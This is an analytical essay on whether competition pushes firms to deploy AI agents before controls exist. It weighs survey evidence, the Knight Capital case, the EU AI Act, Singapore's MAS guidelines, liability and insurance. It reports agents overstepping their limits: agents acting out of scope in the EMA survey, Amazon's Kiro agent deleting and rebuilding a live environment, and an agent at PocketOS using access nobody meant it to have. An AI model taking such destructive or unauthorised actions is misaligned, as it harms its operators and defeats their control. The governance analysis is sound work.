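Managers may believe they must deploy early and still not do so. Blaming competition for dangerous agents requires separate evidence that firms adopt agents faster than they put controls in place, that competition is the cause, and that more harm results. A firm with no rivals could neglect controls because nobody there thought of them, and a firm that rushes could avoid harm by luck.

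Most of the evidence comes from surveys, and most of the surveys come from companies that sell something to the people who read them.

### Whether adoption runs ahead of controls

Deloitte found that only 21% of organisations had mature governance for agents, but only 23% in the same survey used agents at least moderately. These totals don't show how many organisations used agents at that level without mature governance. The share could be as low as about 2% of the sample, if nearly all the organisations with mature governance were also using agents at that level, or as high as 23%, if none were.

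The figures are also more than a year old. Deloitte did the survey in August and September 2025, according to TechTarget's *How agentic AI governance tackles data, security challenges*. In it, 74% of respondents expected their organisation to use agents at least moderately within two years. If they were right, and the share with mature governance stayed at 21%, at least 53% would be using agents without it. But the share with mature governance will probably rise too. In the same survey, 30% of organisations rated themselves highly prepared on AI risk and governance, up six percentage points from a year earlier.

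The results of two newer surveys look worse. *87% say their AI controls need to work better* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a survey by the research firm Vanson Bourne, in which 87% of respondents wanted a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* (Mascellino, 2026) reports one by the research firm Enterprise Management Associates (EMA). Both surveys had sponsors with an interest in the subject. Gadgets Magazine's *79 percent of APAC firms say AI spending is too incremental* (2026) describes the Vanson Bourne survey as a report by the consultancy Avanade, and the web page for EMA's report, *Agents Without Guardrails*, is Cequence's.

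| Survey | Who answered | Sponsor, and what it sells | Headline result | What the wording leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 3,235 leaders involved in their organisations' AI programmes | Deloitte itself, which sells advice on AI | 21% have mature governance for agents | Respondents decided what counts as mature |
| Vanson Bourne | 3,600 business decision-makers at companies with over $500 million in revenue | Avanade, which sells AI consulting | 87% need better approval, monitoring and control | The question covers all AI, and "better" could mean slightly better |
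| EMA | 202 IT and security leaders at organisations with at least 1,000 employees | Cequence, which sells software to control agents | 65% have seen an agent act out of scope | One trivial case counts as much as fifty serious ones |

EMA surveyed only organisations that were deploying or evaluating agents, so its 65% figure doesn't describe companies in general. Even if EMA had chosen its 202 respondents at random, the margin of error would be about seven percentage points either way.

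More than half of Vanson Bourne's respondents also said their AI systems could act within set rules without routine review, or finish whole processes with no human approval. But the question covered five kinds of AI, including robotic process automation, a form of conventional automation that firms often have good reason to run without approval.

Cequence, which sponsored EMA's survey, has the most obvious commercial interest in its result. On its page, it promises to explain how to enforce control "at the moment an agent acts", which is what the product it advertises there is meant to do. EMA's report recommends checking an agent's authorisation while the agent is running. The Five Eyes cyber security agencies recommend the same check and have no product to sell, so Cequence's interest doesn't make the advice wrong. But the company probably influenced which problems the survey asked about.

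Small differences in survey wording can produce very different numbers. The Cloud Security Alliance reports that 82% of enterprises have unknown agents in their systems, in a survey release that also promotes Token Security, a company that sells a way to find them. In EMA's survey, 47% lacked a reliable inventory of agents, and in one by the accounting and consulting firm EY, 26% said they couldn't detect unauthorised agents. All three figures could be true, because a firm may discover an agent it didn't know about when its detection works.

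Several survey sponsors have asked whether AI is outpacing the firm's ability to manage it. EconoTimes' *AI Governance Reviews Slow Projects as Oversight Struggles to Keep Pace* (2026) cites IBM's finding that 77% of technology executives said it is. These answers show general unease, which is weaker evidence than a report of a missing control.

EMA's more specific questions are therefore the most useful. Of its respondents, 94% were at least somewhat confident that their agents had no more access than they needed, but only 32.7% gave agents least privilege, so at least 61% were confident without having the control that would justify it. Only 34.2% checked whether an agent was authorised at the moment it acted, and just over 46% couldn't easily reconstruct what a particular agent had done over the past 30 days. Meanwhile, 46% were already scaling agents across several departments.

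So the first claim is probably true of many large organisations that use agents, though nobody has a good estimate of how many. The missing controls include permissions and logs, which are among the hardest to add later.

### What a missed deadline shows

EY's September 2026 survey comes closer to showing that some firms knowingly skip controls. EY (2026) concludes that companies' processes and controls are not keeping pace with their use of autonomous systems. The detailed figures come from *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* (Neely, 2026), a summary by an adviser on AI governance. EY surveyed 202 senior decision-makers at US public companies worth more than a billion dollars. 98% of the companies had a formal AI governance policy and 91% were testing or deploying agents, yet 47% acknowledged that someone had bypassed governance to meet a deployment deadline.

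Gonzalez (2026), in *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance*, reports the same 47% but describes the motive as deploying AI faster. The two versions differ slightly, because a team that skips a review to meet a repeatedly postponed deadline may not be deploying quickly.

Neither version shows how serious the bypass was. A company with 200 AI projects counts towards the 47% if one team once skipped a form, as does a company that routinely skips its security tests. The figure is still hard to dismiss, because respondents had little reason to invent something embarrassing about their employer.

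The survey also offers some evidence of what firms miss when they skip a review. Among organisations that put deployments through formal assurance reviews, 92% found problems, and the reviews changed decisions about deployment. The 92% seems to be a share of organisations rather than agents, so a firm that reviewed 30 agents and found one with excessive access would count. EY also sells assurance services, so it has an interest in this result. Even so, a review can find a fault and change a decision, which a policy document can't do, and a team that bypasses the review loses that chance.

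None of this proves a race to deploy, because teams can also skip controls to meet deadlines that competitors did not cause. Suppose the manufacturer's licence for its old invoicing software expires on 31 March, and renewing it for a year would cost £80,000. The project team skips the test of bank-detail changes so that the purchasing agent can take over on 1 April. The team has bypassed governance to meet a deadline that would be the same even if every other manufacturer promised to wait a year.

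Deadlines also come from annual budgets, a manager's bonus, or a date set in a January presentation. Suppose instead that the sales director chose 1 April because a competitor will start paying suppliers within 24 hours from that date, and the manufacturer fears losing its best suppliers. Competition would then be causing the deadline, but an employee would answer EY's question the same way whether the deadline came from a competitor or from inside the company.

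The manufacturer can fix the licence problem on its own, by paying for another year or starting the tests earlier, but it can't remove the competitor's deadline.

### Rivals, boards and vendors

The most direct evidence of pressure from competitors comes from Trend Micro's *Organizations Overlook AI Risk as Governance Fails to Keep Up* (2026), a survey of 3,700 business and IT decision-makers. It found that 67% had felt pressure to approve AI despite security concerns. One in seven described those concerns as "extreme" but said they were overridden to keep pace with competitors and internal demand.

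It isn't clear whether the one in seven refers to all respondents, about 14%, or only to those who felt pressure, which would make it about 10% of the total. The question also combines pressure from competitors with internal demand, so a security manager who approved a tool because the sales team kept asking for it would give the same answer as one who feared a rival. Trend Micro sells AI security, so it gains from showing that firms approve AI before securing it.

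Other surveys mention competition but measure attitudes. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 87% of respondents said that AI projects need faster authorisation for their company to stay competitive. Of that group, 91% also wanted the approval and control process to be more effective, so about 79% of all respondents wanted it to be both faster and more effective. A firm may want both because its process is slow and also misses problems. These answers aren't evidence that anyone deployed early.

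In February 2026 EY surveyed 500 leaders at large US technology companies and found that 85% of their organisations put speed to market first. The alternative, chosen by 15%, was "exhaustive pre-launch vetting and total regulatory alignment", so a company that tests its riskiest agents thoroughly but deploys low-risk ones straight away would have to choose speed. In the same survey, 97% called autonomous AI a high or essential priority for their long-term competitive strategy. But the survey defined autonomous AI as systems that can do any intellectual task at or above human level, which is far more than a purchasing agent does.

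Boards and chief executives can make a project harder to stop even if they never ask anyone to hurry. In the February survey, half of the leaders said the people in charge of AI governance could halt an important or revenue-generating project on their own authority. Another 42% said this needed the board's or chief executive's involvement. A risk manager might find on a Thursday that an agent due to launch on Monday can edit bank details. A manager who couldn't halt the launch alone would have to persuade a chief executive who may already have told investors the date.

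Companies that sell AI services also add pressure. Avanade's chief executive, Chris Howarth, complained in response to the Vanson Bourne results that most organisations use AI to improve their business model when they should use it to replace that model. The same survey found that many of those organisations want better controls over the AI they already have. Deloitte begins its advice on agents by declaring that the race to build an "agent workforce" is on, but later argues that safety may matter more than moving first.

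Grant Thornton's *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), from another accounting firm, finds that 58% of organisations with fully integrated AI report revenue growth from it, compared with 15% of those still running pilots. Pilots are small by design and may not have had time to raise revenue, and companies already growing may have had more money to spend on AI. A director who sees the comparison might still conclude that waiting loses revenue.

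There is little published evidence on how much investors push firms to deploy agents. Spending has continued despite poor returns, which is at least consistent with such a push. Kelly (2026), in *'Organizations will not generate cost savings from AI at this point'*, reports that the advisory firm Gartner found just 3% of organisations had achieved the cost savings they wanted through productivity gains. More than a third of AI projects had run over budget, yet business leaders still favoured investing. They might fear falling behind, or expect the savings to take longer than they first thought.

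Comparing firms' plans before and after a rival's announcement would give better evidence, as would asking managers whether they would have waited if their rivals had. For now, the second claim is plausible for some firms. The Trend Micro figures suggest that pressure sometimes overrides even severe concerns, but they don't show how often competition was the deciding reason. GovTech in Singapore deployed coding agents across government even though it had no rival that could take its customers, so some of the demand for agents has nothing to do with competition.

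### Amazon and the Kiro outage

Tracing a failure back to pressure is difficult even at Amazon, which reporters follow closely. In February 2026 the Financial Times reported that Amazon wanted 80% of its developers to use AI for coding at least once a week and was tracking how many did.

The newspaper also described a 13-hour outage in December 2025 at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud division. Engineers had let Kiro, a coding agent that Amazon uses and sells, make changes to a live system. According to people familiar with the matter, the agent decided to delete and rebuild the environment it was working on.

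The agent could do this because Amazon treated it as an extension of the engineer operating it and gave it the same permissions. A second person normally had to approve such a change, but this one needed no approval. Amazon later required peer review for access to live systems.

Amazon replied that the cause was user error, not AI error. It said Kiro asks for authorisation by default, the engineer had broader permissions than expected, and any developer tool or manual change could have caused the same problem. It also stressed that the outage affected one service in part of mainland China.

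Much of this reply could be true, and the way Amazon deployed the agent may still be at fault. Amazon's explanation and the newspaper's both suggest that permissions were too broad. If an engineer with the same access could have caused the same outage by hand, that problem existed before Amazon introduced Kiro. But an engineer who has to type each command has more chances to notice what is about to happen. The deletion at PocketOS also depended on access that nobody had meant the agent to use.

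The peer review is the clearest evidence that Amazon deployed the agent before one of its controls was complete. The company already required a second approval for other changes, but extended that rule to this kind of access only after an outage.

It is much less clear that the 80% target caused this. A target for weekly use gives developers a reason to try an agent on more of their work, including work that doesn't suit it. Showing that the target mattered here would require knowing whether the engineer would have used Kiro without it, and whether anyone had left out the second approval to save time. It is also unclear from the target why Amazon set it. The company may have wanted to keep up with other technology firms, to cut costs, or to improve a product it sells by having its own staff use it.

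A second dispute followed in March 2026, after outages on Amazon's retail site. The Financial Times reported that an internal briefing had linked a series of incidents partly to AI-assisted changes, and that junior and mid-level engineers would now need a senior colleague to approve such changes. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools and that none involved code written by AI. It also disputed the newspaper's account of the approval rule.

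If the newspaper was right, Amazon had again added an approval step after the damage. By Amazon's account, the March outages were mostly ordinary software failures, which would not belong in a discussion of agents. Outsiders can't tell which account is correct because only Amazon has the change records, so anyone counting agent incidents has to decide whether March adds none, one or several.

### What incident counts can show

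A count of public incidents has no denominator. If the number doubles in a year while the use of agents quadruples, each agent has become safer on average. Publicity changes too, since reporters and researchers look harder for a kind of failure once it is famous. An invented example shows how far a count can mislead:

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs done by agents | 1 million | 4 million |
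| Harmful failures per million jobs | 100 | 50 |
| Harmful failures | 100 | 200 |
| Share that becomes public | 10% | 20% |
| Public incidents | 10 | 40 |

By year 2, agents fail half as often, but they do more harm overall because the number of harmful failures has doubled. Public incidents have quadrupled.

The claim about competition is that firms would have suffered or caused fewer losses if they had waited for controls. To test it, a researcher would have to compare otherwise similar firms that deployed at different speeds.

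Surveys of firms don't solve the problem of the denominator, because firms run very different numbers of agents. Suppose each agent has a 2% chance per year of acting outside its scope, independently of the others. A firm with one agent then has a 2% chance of seeing this happen. For a firm with 50 agents, the chance is:

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%

That is almost the same as EMA's 65%, so EMA's result could come from firms with many fairly reliable agents or from firms with a few unreliable ones.

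TechInformed's report on EMA's result says that 29% of organisations had suffered a measurable impact, 36% had caught the problem before it did material damage, and just over a third knew of no such case. A near miss may even be a good sign, because somebody noticed the problem. A firm without logs can sincerely report that its agents have never overstepped, even if they have. If better monitoring leads firms to find more incidents, those with the best controls could look the most dangerous.

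Vanson Bourne's survey comes closer to testing the effect of deploying quickly. Among firms that had deployed or scaled AI quickly, 46% reported problems with security, privacy, regulation or compliance, and 25% reported losing visibility, control or track of agents' permissions. Without equivalent figures for slower firms, these results don't show whether speed made the problems more likely. A fair comparison would also have to account for fast deployers having more AI in use.

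The EY figures have a similar gap. In the September survey, 36% of companies had suffered an AI incident with material negative effects, and 47% had bypassed governance. These totals don't show whether companies that bypassed governance were more likely to have an incident, because they would be the same if every incident had happened at those companies or if none had.

Some harm comes from employees who use AI tools without waiting for their employer to deploy them, so rushed deployment isn't the only cause. In EY's February survey, 45% of technology executives reported a confirmed or suspected leak of sensitive data in the past year because employees had used unauthorised AI tools. A manager at a Canadian healthcare company told Vanson Bourne's researchers about uploading business information to an AI app despite understanding the security implications, and added that blocking access doesn't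 work.

The best reason to expect more harm from rushed deployment is still that an agent's mistaken actions do more damage the longer they continue. In EMA's survey, 32.2% of respondents could detect and contain such an action automatically within minutes, while 54.5% needed hours and manual work. Firms that skip automatic detection and containment will probably lose more when something goes wrong. How much more they have lost so far is unknown, as is the share due to competitive pressure.

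### Projects that stalled and firms that waited

If competition forced everyone to deploy, few projects would stop for safety reasons. But EMA found that organisations had indefinitely paused or formally discontinued 30% of their agent pilots, and security concerns were a major factor in 48.5% of those cases. That means security helped to stop about one pilot in seven:

30% × 48.5% ≈ 15%

A pilot can remain a risk after it stops. EMA reports that many organisations hadn't cleaned up after their stalled pilots, which had received credentials and access to live systems.

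Other firms are slowed by their own reviews. EconoTimes reports a survey by OneTrust, which sells governance software, in which 96% of respondents said governance requirements had slowed or complicated at least one AI project. 24x7 Magazine reports that 98% of organisations in a study by Apono, a security company, saw friction between adopting AI faster and meeting their security priorities. Almost any large company has had at least one difficult project, so these figures are little evidence of how long the delays were. They suggest that reviews aren't always a formality, and they help explain why a team with a deadline might want to avoid one.

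Companies have probably stopped more projects over money than out of caution. Forrester, a research firm, predicted that companies would postpone 25% of their planned 2026 AI spending to 2027, as finance directors demanded better returns. Gartner forecast in June 2025 that companies would cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs, unclear value or inadequate risk controls. That date is still a year away, so it is too early to know whether Gartner was right. EMA's 30% looks broadly compatible with the forecast, but it covers only pilots and includes paused projects that might restart.

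Gartner has become more openly cautious about AI. Martins (2026), in *Gartner says CIOs must apply the brakes on AI*, reports that its analysts told technology chiefs in November that careless use of AI was the biggest drag on progress.

Firms that could have deployed an agent but decided to wait are better evidence against a race than firms that cancelled projects. A firm that cancelled may have rushed to match a rival, then dropped the agent six months later because it didn't work. During those six months, the agent ran with whatever controls the firm had.

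There are signs that many such firms exist. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 45% of respondents put strong governance, access controls and responsible use among their highest priorities, compared with 26% for deploying AI as quickly as possible. Senior US leaders in EY's December 2026 survey said they would accept slower rollouts and higher overheads to govern autonomous systems and protect their data. These are only stated priorities, though, and nearly half of the companies in EY's September survey had bypassed governance even though almost all had a policy.

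Restrictions on what agents may do are more convincing, because organisations that impose them give up some of the benefit. CPA Practice Advisor's *AI is Scaling Faster Than Accountability, Grant Thornton Survey Finds* reports that 95% of organisations don't let agents make high-stakes decisions without human review, although nearly three in four are testing, scaling or running autonomous AI. This looks much like the distributor's best plan in the two-firm game, which was to start the low-risk tasks at once and hold back the dangerous ones. But only one in five organisations had tested a plan for responding to an AI failure, so most are relying on reviewers to catch mistakes before they do harm.

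## Rules, liability and insurance that change the incentive

In the two-firm game, deploying early left a firm $1 million better off than waiting, whatever its rival did. A remedy can reverse that by reducing the gain from being early or by increasing a careless firm's losses. If the firms face a coordination game instead, it may be enough to convince each one that its rivals will wait. There is a precedent in US stock trading, where the regulator made every broker put controls on automated orders.

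### The Market Access Rule and Knight Capital

Some US brokers used to let customers trade under the broker's identity without checking their orders, a practice known as "naked" access (JD Supra, *SEC adopts new rule*). Checking orders costs money and adds a short delay, so a broker that did so when its competitors didn't risked losing the customers who traded fastest.

In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, adopted Rule 15c3-5, the Market Access Rule. The rule, set out in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), applies to every broker with direct access to an exchange. The broker must block orders that look like mistakes, or that would take the firm or a customer past a preset limit. It must review these controls every year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply. Since all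 these brokers had to add the checks, none could win customers by leaving them out.

The SEC (2011) recorded that three industry groups wanted more time to build the preset limits, and it moved the deadline for some requirements from July to November 2011. In August 2012, Knight Capital, which handled about a tenth of all trading in listed US shares, still had no firm-wide limit that could stop an order.

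The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes how an incomplete software installation made Knight's order router send orders without stopping. The router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to the market. Knight installed new code on the router's eight servers for a new New York Stock Exchange trading programme starting on 1 August, but a technician missed one. That server still held a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003, and the new orders turned it on because they used the same switch. The function had a counter to stop it when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the function, so the server kept sending orders after that point.

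From 212 customer orders, the router produced 4 million trades in about 45 minutes. Knight lost more than $460 million, or about $10 million a minute. It had several controls that might have helped:

| What Knight had | Why it didn't stop the loss |
|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares piled up | Nothing connected the limit to the router |
| A screen showing the firm's positions | It sent no alerts, didn't display the limits and lagged when trading was heavy |
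| 97 automatic emails about the error before the market opened | Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and nobody acted on them |
| A staged installation of the new code | No second technician checked that every server had it |
| A certificate signed by the chief executive | It certified that Knight had "processes" to comply, not that its controls complied |

Staff also had no instructions on when to disconnect the router. While it was still trading, they removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made those servers fail in the same way.

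Knight's compliance department had earlier concluded that the firm satisfied the rule. Its staff had mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that each worked as intended. They hadn't asked what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

The rule did let the SEC punish Knight without proving fraud. This was the first enforcement action under the rule, according to Courthouse News, and Knight also had to hire an independent consultant to examine its controls. But the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital's massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013) reports that the trading loss had already pushed Knight to the edge of bankruptcy, and the fine was less than 3% of that loss. Knight had an enormous financial reason to install a working limit but evidently didn't realise it lacked one, and a penalty can't change a decision about a risk that managers haven't noticed.

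A rule that names a particular control can help if somebody tests the control. *Market Access Rule*, from the brokers' self-regulatory body FINRA, now describes periodic tests as the basis for the chief executive's certificate. We can't tell from Knight's case how many similar accidents the rule has prevented at other brokers.

The precedent fits an AI agent that makes payments quite well, because a finance system can add up payments and refuse the next one, much as a broker can with orders. It fits other agents less well. Every order reaches an exchange in a standard form with a price and a quantity, but no system can total the harm in a day's emails. A single retest in 2005 would have exposed the fault in Knight's old function, whereas an agent may pass the same test 300 times and then fail. The SEC supervises a limited number of registered brokers, while almost any company can deploy an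 agent.

### Reducing the gain from being early

#### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act reaches companies in every industry, but its heaviest duties cover only "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants or assesses people's credit. The manufacturer's purchasing agent would probably fall outside that group. An agent that shortlisted applicants for its warehouse would fall inside it, and under the European Commission's *Article 26* the manufacturer would have to:

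- follow the vendor's instructions for use
- assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it
- monitor the agent, and suspend it and alert the authorities if it appears to present a risk
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months
- tell workers' representatives and affected workers before using it at work, and tell applicants that the agent is involved.

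Article 26 doesn't mention least privilege or spending limits, so these controls depend on the vendor's instructions or the manufacturer's own judgement. VDE, a German engineering association, says that public bodies, and banks that use AI to check creditworthiness, must also assess the effect on people's fundamental rights.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit. The rules for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, now start on 2 August 2028.

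Some lighter duties already apply. Since August, providers and deployers of certain systems have had to meet transparency rules, including a duty to tell people that they are dealing with AI (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Organisations must also take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, which is a relaxation of the original duty, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

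One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards for complying with the rules. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published one standard by October 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the Commission wanted to start the high-risk rules only after confirming that the standards were ready. Parliament and the member states chose fixed dates instead.

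A fixed date is better for firms that want to know when their rivals must comply. But firms that spent money to be ready by August 2026 saw their unprepared rivals get another 16 months. If firms expect a second postponement, fewer will prepare for December 2027. *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* (Clancy, 2026) reports that banks received the delay more warmly.

The Act also rewards early launches. The high-risk rules won't apply to a system on the market before the start date unless its design later changes significantly. The exemption also covers new copies of the same type and model. A vendor that first sells a hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling it unchanged without complying, while a rival that launched in January 2028 would have to comply from its first sale. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

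The exemption may not last long for agents, because replacing the underlying model could well count as a significant change. But the prospect of losing the exemption gives a vendor a reason to delay a redesign, even one that would make the agent safer.

Critics object to the Act's burden as well as its timing. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the amendments are mostly cosmetic. Fixed compliance costs favour large firms, which can spread them over more agents. The EU gives smaller firms some relief. The maximum fine for breaking a deployer's duties is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher for a large company and whichever is lower for a smaller one, so a smaller firm with a turnover of €20 million faces at most €600,000.

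It is harder to prevent companies from complying only on paper. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* warns that companies offer an organisational chart as proof of human oversight. It recommends asking for the reviewer's name, what prompts that person to intervene, and a record of what happened when the system went wrong. An inspector who asked Knight for similar evidence might have found that its $2 million limit wasn't connected to anything.

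#### Financial supervisors

Singapore's central bank, the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), issued AI guidelines on 7 October 2026 for every financial institution it supervises. The main expectations include clear accountability and managing risk throughout an AI system's life, according to Xinhua's *Singapore issues AI risk-management guidelines for financial institutions* (2026). CNA's *Financial institutions remain accountable for third-party AI under new MAS guidelines* (2026) reports that an institution also remains accountable for AI that another company develops or operates for it.

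The Monetary Authority of Singapore's (MAS) requirements on oversight and risk management take effect in October 2027, and those on controls throughout an AI system's life in October 2028, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management*. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector* that MAS will ask the industry in 2027 what further guidance it needs on agents. Breaking MAS guidelines is not an offence, but MAS can take it into account when it assesses an institution.

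The closest thing to the Market Access Rule for agents is *Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime* (SAFR), a voluntary scheme that MAS and a group of financial firms published in July 2026. According to Xinhua's *Singapore unveils safeguards framework for AI agents in finance* (2026), a checkpoint verifies and records each action an agent proposes before the action goes ahead. If an agent authorised to move up to S$500,000 proposed a S$2 million transfer, the checkpoint would refuse it. Firms have tested the scheme in payments, wealth management and compliance reviews.

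MAS is also developing a "know your agent" protocol, which would let a bank check the identity, authority and mandate of a customer's agent. Tan (2026) reports in *MAS lays groundwork for AI agents to make payments, manage funds* that many institutions have no terms or channels for such agents yet. In the meantime, the head of MAS has warned people not to give agents their login details, according to Goh (2026) in *Don't give AI agents your financial accounts login details*.

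Banks could control access to payments by refusing agents that fail these checks, much as brokers control access to an exchange. A manufacturer in a hurry could skip its own review, but its agent couldn't pay anyone through those banks without a valid mandate.

Britain relies on existing rules. Ropes & Gray (2026) reports that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) doesn't plan any specifically for AI. The FCA's chief data officer told Reuters that the regulator would hold bosses responsible through the senior managers regime, which makes named executives personally accountable for parts of a firm (*Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator*, 2025). Mondaq's *Decision making in modern financial services* says that a firm should list each material use of AI among one such manager's responsibilities, and that this person should understand the model well enough to evaluate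 its risks.

Personal accountability gives a manager a reason to resist a rushed launch even if the firm would profit from it. But accountability can fail. At Knight, the chief executive signed a defective certificate without noticing the error, and eight senior employees had signed similar statements.

The banks' trade association, UK Finance (2025), accepts that firms need clarity about agents but opposes introducing new rules or guidance "prematurely". Early rules could require the wrong controls. But in January 2026 a parliamentary committee criticised the British authorities for a "wait-and-see" approach and asked the FCA for practical guidance by the end of the year. A manager can't work out from general duties whether an agent needs a spending cap, so the firm that reads them most loosely can deploy first. Guidance limited to a few tested controls, such as caps and logs, would address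 both concerns reasonably well.

Revised US guidance on the risks of financial models leaves out generative and agentic AI, as Certavixx Technologies, a vendor with an interest in the subject, points out. In January, FINRA published a discussion of how to supervise agents, which Sheppard Mullin's *FINRA highlights supervisory risks and use cases for agentic AI* summarises. Internationally, the Financial Stability Board has proposed 12 sound practices. It accepts that people can't continuously monitor every decision an agent makes and recommends adding AI monitors, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*.

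The main documents differ greatly in legal force:

| Document | Whom it covers | Force | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Vendors and users of high-risk AI | Law, with fines | December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, transparency duties | Vendors and users of certain AI systems | Law, with fines | August 2026 |
| UK senior managers regime | Senior managers of financial firms | Law, not specific to AI | Already applies |
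| MAS guidelines | Financial institutions in Singapore | Supervisory expectation | October 2027 and October 2028 |
| SAFR | Financial firms that choose to use it | Voluntary | July 2026 |
| Financial Stability Board practices | Financial institutions worldwide | Voluntary, still a proposal | Not final |
| Five Eyes guidance and IMDA's framework | Any organisation | Voluntary | Published in 2026 |

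Firms are deploying agents well before these dates. In a June 2026 Cloud Security Alliance report cited by CIO Dive, 62% of financial firms had deployed agents, and 93% of those firms gave the agents some autonomy. MAS's expectations on life-cycle controls take effect more than two years after that report.

#### Policies that speed adoption

Governments also encourage firms to adopt AI. Singapore's 2026 budget lets a company deduct 400% of qualifying AI spending from its taxable income, on up to S$50,000 a year for two tax years. At the 17% company tax rate, this cuts the after-tax cost of S$50,000 in spending from S$41,500 under a normal deduction to S$16,000.

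The deduction helps a firm whether or not its rivals deploy, so it doesn't start a race by itself, but it rewards early spending because it covers only two tax years. Its effect on safety depends on whether firms can deduct the cost of permissions, logs and tests as well as the cost of the agent. A government could require a successful shutdown drill before paying the subsidy, so that the money makes controls cheaper and doesn't reward firms for skipping them.

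MAS promotes both AI agents and controls on them. Six weeks after it issued its guidelines, MAS (2026) announced initiatives to support Singapore's "National AI Missions" in finance. The two aims are compatible as long as the controls don't arrive two years after the agents.

### Increasing the loss a firm bears

#### Liability

Courts can make a firm pay for losses its customers would otherwise bear. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia considered a dispute over advice from a chatbot on the airline's website. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, the chatbot told him he could buy a full-price ticket and claim the bereavement discount afterwards. A page the chatbot linked to contradicted this, and Air Canada refused the refund.

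Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for the chatbot's answers, which the tribunal took as suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this and held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, had failed to take reasonable care to make it accurate, and couldn't expect customers to check one page against another. Air Canada had to pay about C$650 in damages, plus interest and fees.

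The decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot only gave information. Still, a firm would struggle to argue that it is less responsible for an agent that has its credentials and acts in its name than for a chatbot. Most US states have also adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, under which software can form a contract even if no person reviewed the terms. If an American manufacturer's purchasing agent accepts a price rise by email, the manufacturer may well have to pay it.

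A firm won't delay a launch to avoid paying C$650. Suppose an airline's chatbot misleads 1,000 passengers, each of whom loses C$650, but only 20 bring a claim. The passengers lose C$650,000 and the airline pays C$13,000, or 2% of the damage. Collective claims and fines can make the airline pay more, but when small losses are spread over many people, liability alone probably changes a firm's incentives very little. Liability matters more to a distributor that sends a hospital the wrong goods, since the hospital has lawyers and a large loss to recover.

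Vendors may share the liability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California allowed a job applicant's discrimination claim against Workday to proceed, on the theory that the company had acted as the legal agent of employers that used its screening software. The ruling did not decide whether Workday had discriminated. The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products put on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product. It requires manufacturers to compensate people for injury, damaged property and lost personal data caused by a defect, but it does not cover companies' lost profits.

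A business that buys an agent therefore depends mostly on its contract. Software vendors commonly limit their liability to about a year's fees. If the manufacturer pays £60,000 a year and its agent sends £250,000 to a fraudster, the manufacturer can recover at most £60,000 from the vendor with that limit. The limit gives the manufacturer a strong reason to install its own controls, but weakens the vendor's reason to fix a fault that affects 500 customers. Large customers can negotiate a higher limit, but small ones usually must accept the standard terms.

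A liability claim also can't recover more than a firm owns. A start-up with £100,000 in the bank may treat a possible £5 million claim as if it were £100,000. Requiring such firms to carry insurance would help, if insurers are willing to cover them.

#### Insurance

An insurer can charge firms for missing controls before anything goes wrong, but only if the premium depends on those controls. In the two-firm game, if an insurer covered every loss and charged both firms the same premium, deploying early would cost a firm nothing extra, and its advantage over waiting would rise from $1 million to $4 million. If the insurer instead charged a firm without controls $5 million more, waiting would be better by $1 million.

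Cyber insurance offers some reason for hope. After heavy ransomware losses around 2020, many insurers began to require multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) before offering cover. Insurers can ask similar questions about agents, such as whether each has its own identity and how quickly staff can switch it off.

Some insurers have chosen to exclude AI instead. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced optional clauses that remove generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion leaves the whole loss with the firm, which should make it more careful, but only if it notices the exclusion when it renews its policy. A firm that wrongly believes it has cover will take the same risks as before, and may be unable to pay the customers it injures.

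Specialist AI insurance exists but is narrow. In 2025 the start-up Armilla launched a policy through insurers at Lloyd's of London for losses from faulty AI tools. Armilla assesses the system beforehand, and the policy pays if the system later performs worse than expected. A single wrong answer from a chatbot, like the one Air Canada's gave, wouldn't necessarily be covered.

Insurers have very little loss data from which to set a premium. Suppose one has covered 200 similar agents for a year without a claim. By the 3/*n* rule used for clean test runs, the yearly chance of a claim could still be as high as:

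3 ÷ 200 = 1.5%

If a claim would cost £1 million and had up to a 1.5% chance of happening, the expected cost could be up to £15,000 per agent. If the true chance were 0.05%, the expected cost would be £500. A cautious insurer might then charge thirty times the expected cost, and careful firms would go without cover.

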